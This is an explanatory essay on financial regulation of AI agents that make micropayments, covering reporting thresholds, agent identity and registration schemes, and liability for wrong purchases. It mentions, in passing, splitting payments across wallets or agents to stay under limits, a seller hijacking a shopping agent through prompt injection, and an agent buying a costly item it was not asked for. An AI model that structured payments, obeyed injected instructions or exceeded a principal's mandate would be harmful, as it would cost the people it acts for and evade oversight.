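| Rule | Applies from | Number of one-cent payments equal to that amount |
|---|---|---|
| US travel rule and recordkeeping | $3,000 for one transfer | 300,000 |
| Withdrawn US plan for cross-border transfers | $250 for one transfer | 25,000 |
| US suspicious-activity reports by money transmitters | $2,000, including related payments | 200,000 |
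| EU travel rule between providers | No minimum | 1 |

The duty to report suspicious activity is the only American rule in the table that adds payments together, and someone still has to recognise that the payments are related. If an operator divided $2,000 among 337 wallets, the number lnpay used on Base, each wallet would spend less than $6.

Counting payments instead of dollars creates too many alerts. A compliance department might raise an alert for every 50 payments a customer makes, a limit that might suit a person. An agent that made 100,000 payments totaling $1,000 would set off 2,000 alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost $5,000, five times the amount the agent paid.

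The authorities would also have many more reports to handle. Between January 2015 and November 2025, FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious-activity reports that named a particular stablecoin. If businesses reported one in 1,000 of the roughly 313,000 daily payments that Bitquery counted on Base in August 2026, they would file as many in less than six months.

The European approach covers every payment between providers but may cost too much. If handling the names cost a tenth of a cent per transfer, the 100,000 transfers would cost $100, or 10% of their value. A provider could avoid most of this cost by settling in batches. If it combined 300,000 one-cent payments into a single $3,000 transfer to another regulated business, the American travel rule would apply too. The transfer would then include the names, but only private records would show the individual purchases.

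A better alarm might be triggered by changes in behaviour, such as when an agent that normally buys 1,000 pages a day from three sellers suddenly buys 50,000 from a seller that opened yesterday. But an alarm is only useful if someone can act on it, and Hodge points out that an agent's payment leaves no obvious place for a hold or a review queue. A wallet provider or a facilitator could build one in, but not for every payment without losing the speed that agents need.

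### What regulators have written about agents

Financial regulators have so far discussed AI agents mainly as a tool for crime. In July 2026, FATF warned that criminals may use AI agents to find weaknesses in blockchain programs and plan attacks on them. It also described fake video interviews that persuaded people to install malware or give access to their wallets, which led to the theft of more than $1 million. Criminals who run openly available models on their own hardware can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services and use AI to plan the route stolen money takes.

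FATF wants supervisors to consider these risks, including whether businesses can detect deepfakes and invented identities. Detecting them matters for ordinary agent payments too, because a wallet can be reliably linked to a person only if an exchange or wallet provider checked the right person. FATF's warning does not address agents that make lawful purchases for their principals. Fenwick notes that existing financial and consumer laws assume a human decided on each transaction.

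### Proposals for agent identity

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, in which a trusted service outside the agent would tie its actions to a person or company with a legal identity. The service could build on OpenID, which lets one website confirm a user's identity to another. The paper also proposes certificates for an agent's properties or behaviour, and IDs for individual agents, which would help an investigator distinguish two agents with the same owner.

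For the one-cent purchase, this might work as follows:

1. The exchange checks the company's identity when it opens an account, as the law already requires.
2. It issues a signed credential stating that a verified business is responsible for the agent with a given key.
3. The agent attaches the credential to its request and signs the request with that key.
4. Olostep checks both signatures and keeps the credential with its record of the sale.

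Olostep would not need to know who the company is. If the agent later did harm, an authority could take the credential to the exchange and ask for the company's name, which would show who was behind the payment but not why the agent made it.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the infrastructure paper, has also argued for legal regimes to register and identify autonomous agents. Company law offers a model. A registered company can own property and sue in its own name, and in exchange it gives the state an address where people suing it can deliver legal papers. Many US states also bar an out-of-state company from suing in their courts until it registers there. A similar rule for agents could make it hard for an unregistered agent's principal to collect a debt.

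Some firms already sell "know your agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. In 2025 the identity-checking company Trulioo and the payments startup PayOS proposed a "Digital Agent Passport". They would verify an agent's developer, tie the passport to a particular version of the code and record the user's permission. Tying it to the code would deal with a weakness of the ERC-8004 register, where an agent can keep its identity after its model changes. But the agent would then need a new passport each time its developer updated the code.

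In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how existing standards for identifying users and software could apply to AI agents. The paper concentrates on agents inside organisations, which is an easier problem than an open market because an employer can give each agent an identity and withdraw it. NIST's standards are also generally voluntary for private companies.

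### Objections to registration

Cost is a serious objection only if somebody has to repeat the identity check often, which most of these proposals avoid. A $2 check done once adds two-thousandths of a cent to each of the company's 100,000 purchases, whereas checking every purchase would cost $200,000.

Small developers would still pay proportionally more. A student whose agent spends $5 on an experiment would pay an extra 40% for the same $2 check, and might lack the documents that a company has. Regulators could exempt agents below a spending limit, but with a $50 limit, an operator could avoid registering by splitting the company's $1,000 among 20 agents. An exemption per person would be harder to abuse than one per agent, but somebody would have to verify each person.

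Registration could also become a means of surveillance. If every purchase used the same credential, sellers could combine their records and reconstruct a company's research or a person's interests. Using a different credential with each seller would make this harder, because only the issuer could connect them, but the issuer would then hold a very sensitive list. Requiring a court order would limit officials' access to the list, but not the damage from a leak or a dishonest employee.

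The most difficult objection is that criminals would not register. They could run an open model on a rented server and pay from an unhosted wallet, or buy a credential from somebody willing to register it in their own name. Supporters can reply that the law doesn't need to reach every agent to be useful. If large sellers, hosts and exchanges refused unregistered agents, those agents would have fewer places to spend money. Registration would also make it easier to find principals who have no reason to hide but whose agents cause harm by accident.

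This reply depends on sellers having a reason to turn away agents without credentials. Olostep earns the same cent whether or not an agent is anonymous, and if it asked for credentials, a competitor could take the sale. Voluntary schemes are therefore most likely to catch on where sellers already lose money to fraud, as in online shopping, and least likely to where data sells for one cent.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

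In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be one. Courts are more likely to treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The user can't sue the program, and usually can't get out of a purchase by arguing that the program went beyond its instructions.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts that two programs make even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If someone steals a company's key and uses it to make a payment, the blockchain could therefore accept the payment even though the company is not necessarily bound to a contract.

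The state act lets a person cancel some mistaken purchases, such as when they type 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives them no chance to correct the number. This protection applies only when an individual makes the error while dealing with someone else's program, so it does not cover a buyer whose own agent orders a second, identical snowboard by mistake.

Courts have enforced automated trades even at extreme prices. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. Because the programs only followed their code, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing it. That approach will be harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may not have had any particular purchase in mind.

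Payment law may protect a consumer when contract law doesn't. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised debit-card payments. The limit is $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card. But CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, warns that this protection may not apply when an agent made the payment. The law generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or its credentials to another person who then misused them.

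Suppose an agent with a shopper's debit card buys a $900 snowboard instead of the $60 helmet it was told to find. If the $50 limit applied, the bank would have to absorb the other $850 or recover it from the seller. Otherwise, the shopper could be responsible for the full $900. CBA's members would benefit from the second reading, but it is plausible. The shopper could reply that software is not a "person", so the exception for lending a card does not apply. A bank would then say that the shopper made the payment using a tool, which would make it authorised anyway.

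The reply is stronger if a dishonest seller took control of the agent through prompt injection, because the payment benefits somebody the shopper never trusted. An AP2 mandate could help show what the shopper had allowed, but the parties would still have to agree on whether a manipulated choice within the mandate's limits was authorised. Credit-card law separately gives shoppers some rights to withhold payment in a dispute with a seller, and card companies can offer more protection than the law requires.

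CBA also expects new payment methods with fewer consumer protections. USDC may be one of them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to some stablecoin accounts, then withdrew the proposal that May. The Act protects only consumers, so it would not help the company that bought web pages for its market report.

A buyer may have a better claim against the seller. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong fare information its website's chatbot gave a customer. The same reasoning would make it hard for a business to deny responsibility for false claims by its sales agent. The buyer would still have to find the business, which may be identifiable only by a blockchain address, and prove what its agent wrote. The claim would be worth one cent for a single bad page, and only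 $1,000 even if all 100,000 pages were useless.

Some contracts will decide in advance who bears a loss. A wallet provider could promise to refund purchases outside the limits its customer set, or an AI company could disclaim responsibility for what its model buys. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", ways to reverse an agent's actions after a mistake or an attack. A card network could reverse a payment fairly easily, but a payer can recover a settled USDC payment only if the recipient returns it or the issuer intervenes.

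Liability is hardest to enforce when an agent controls its own wallet. A victim could sue whoever launched the agent, as Xu proposes, if that person is identifiable and has money. The agent's own funds might cover the loss, but an ordinary court order cannot make software with a sealed key transfer them. If the funds were in USDC, the court could order Circle to freeze them and, where the law allowed, issue the same amount to the victim.
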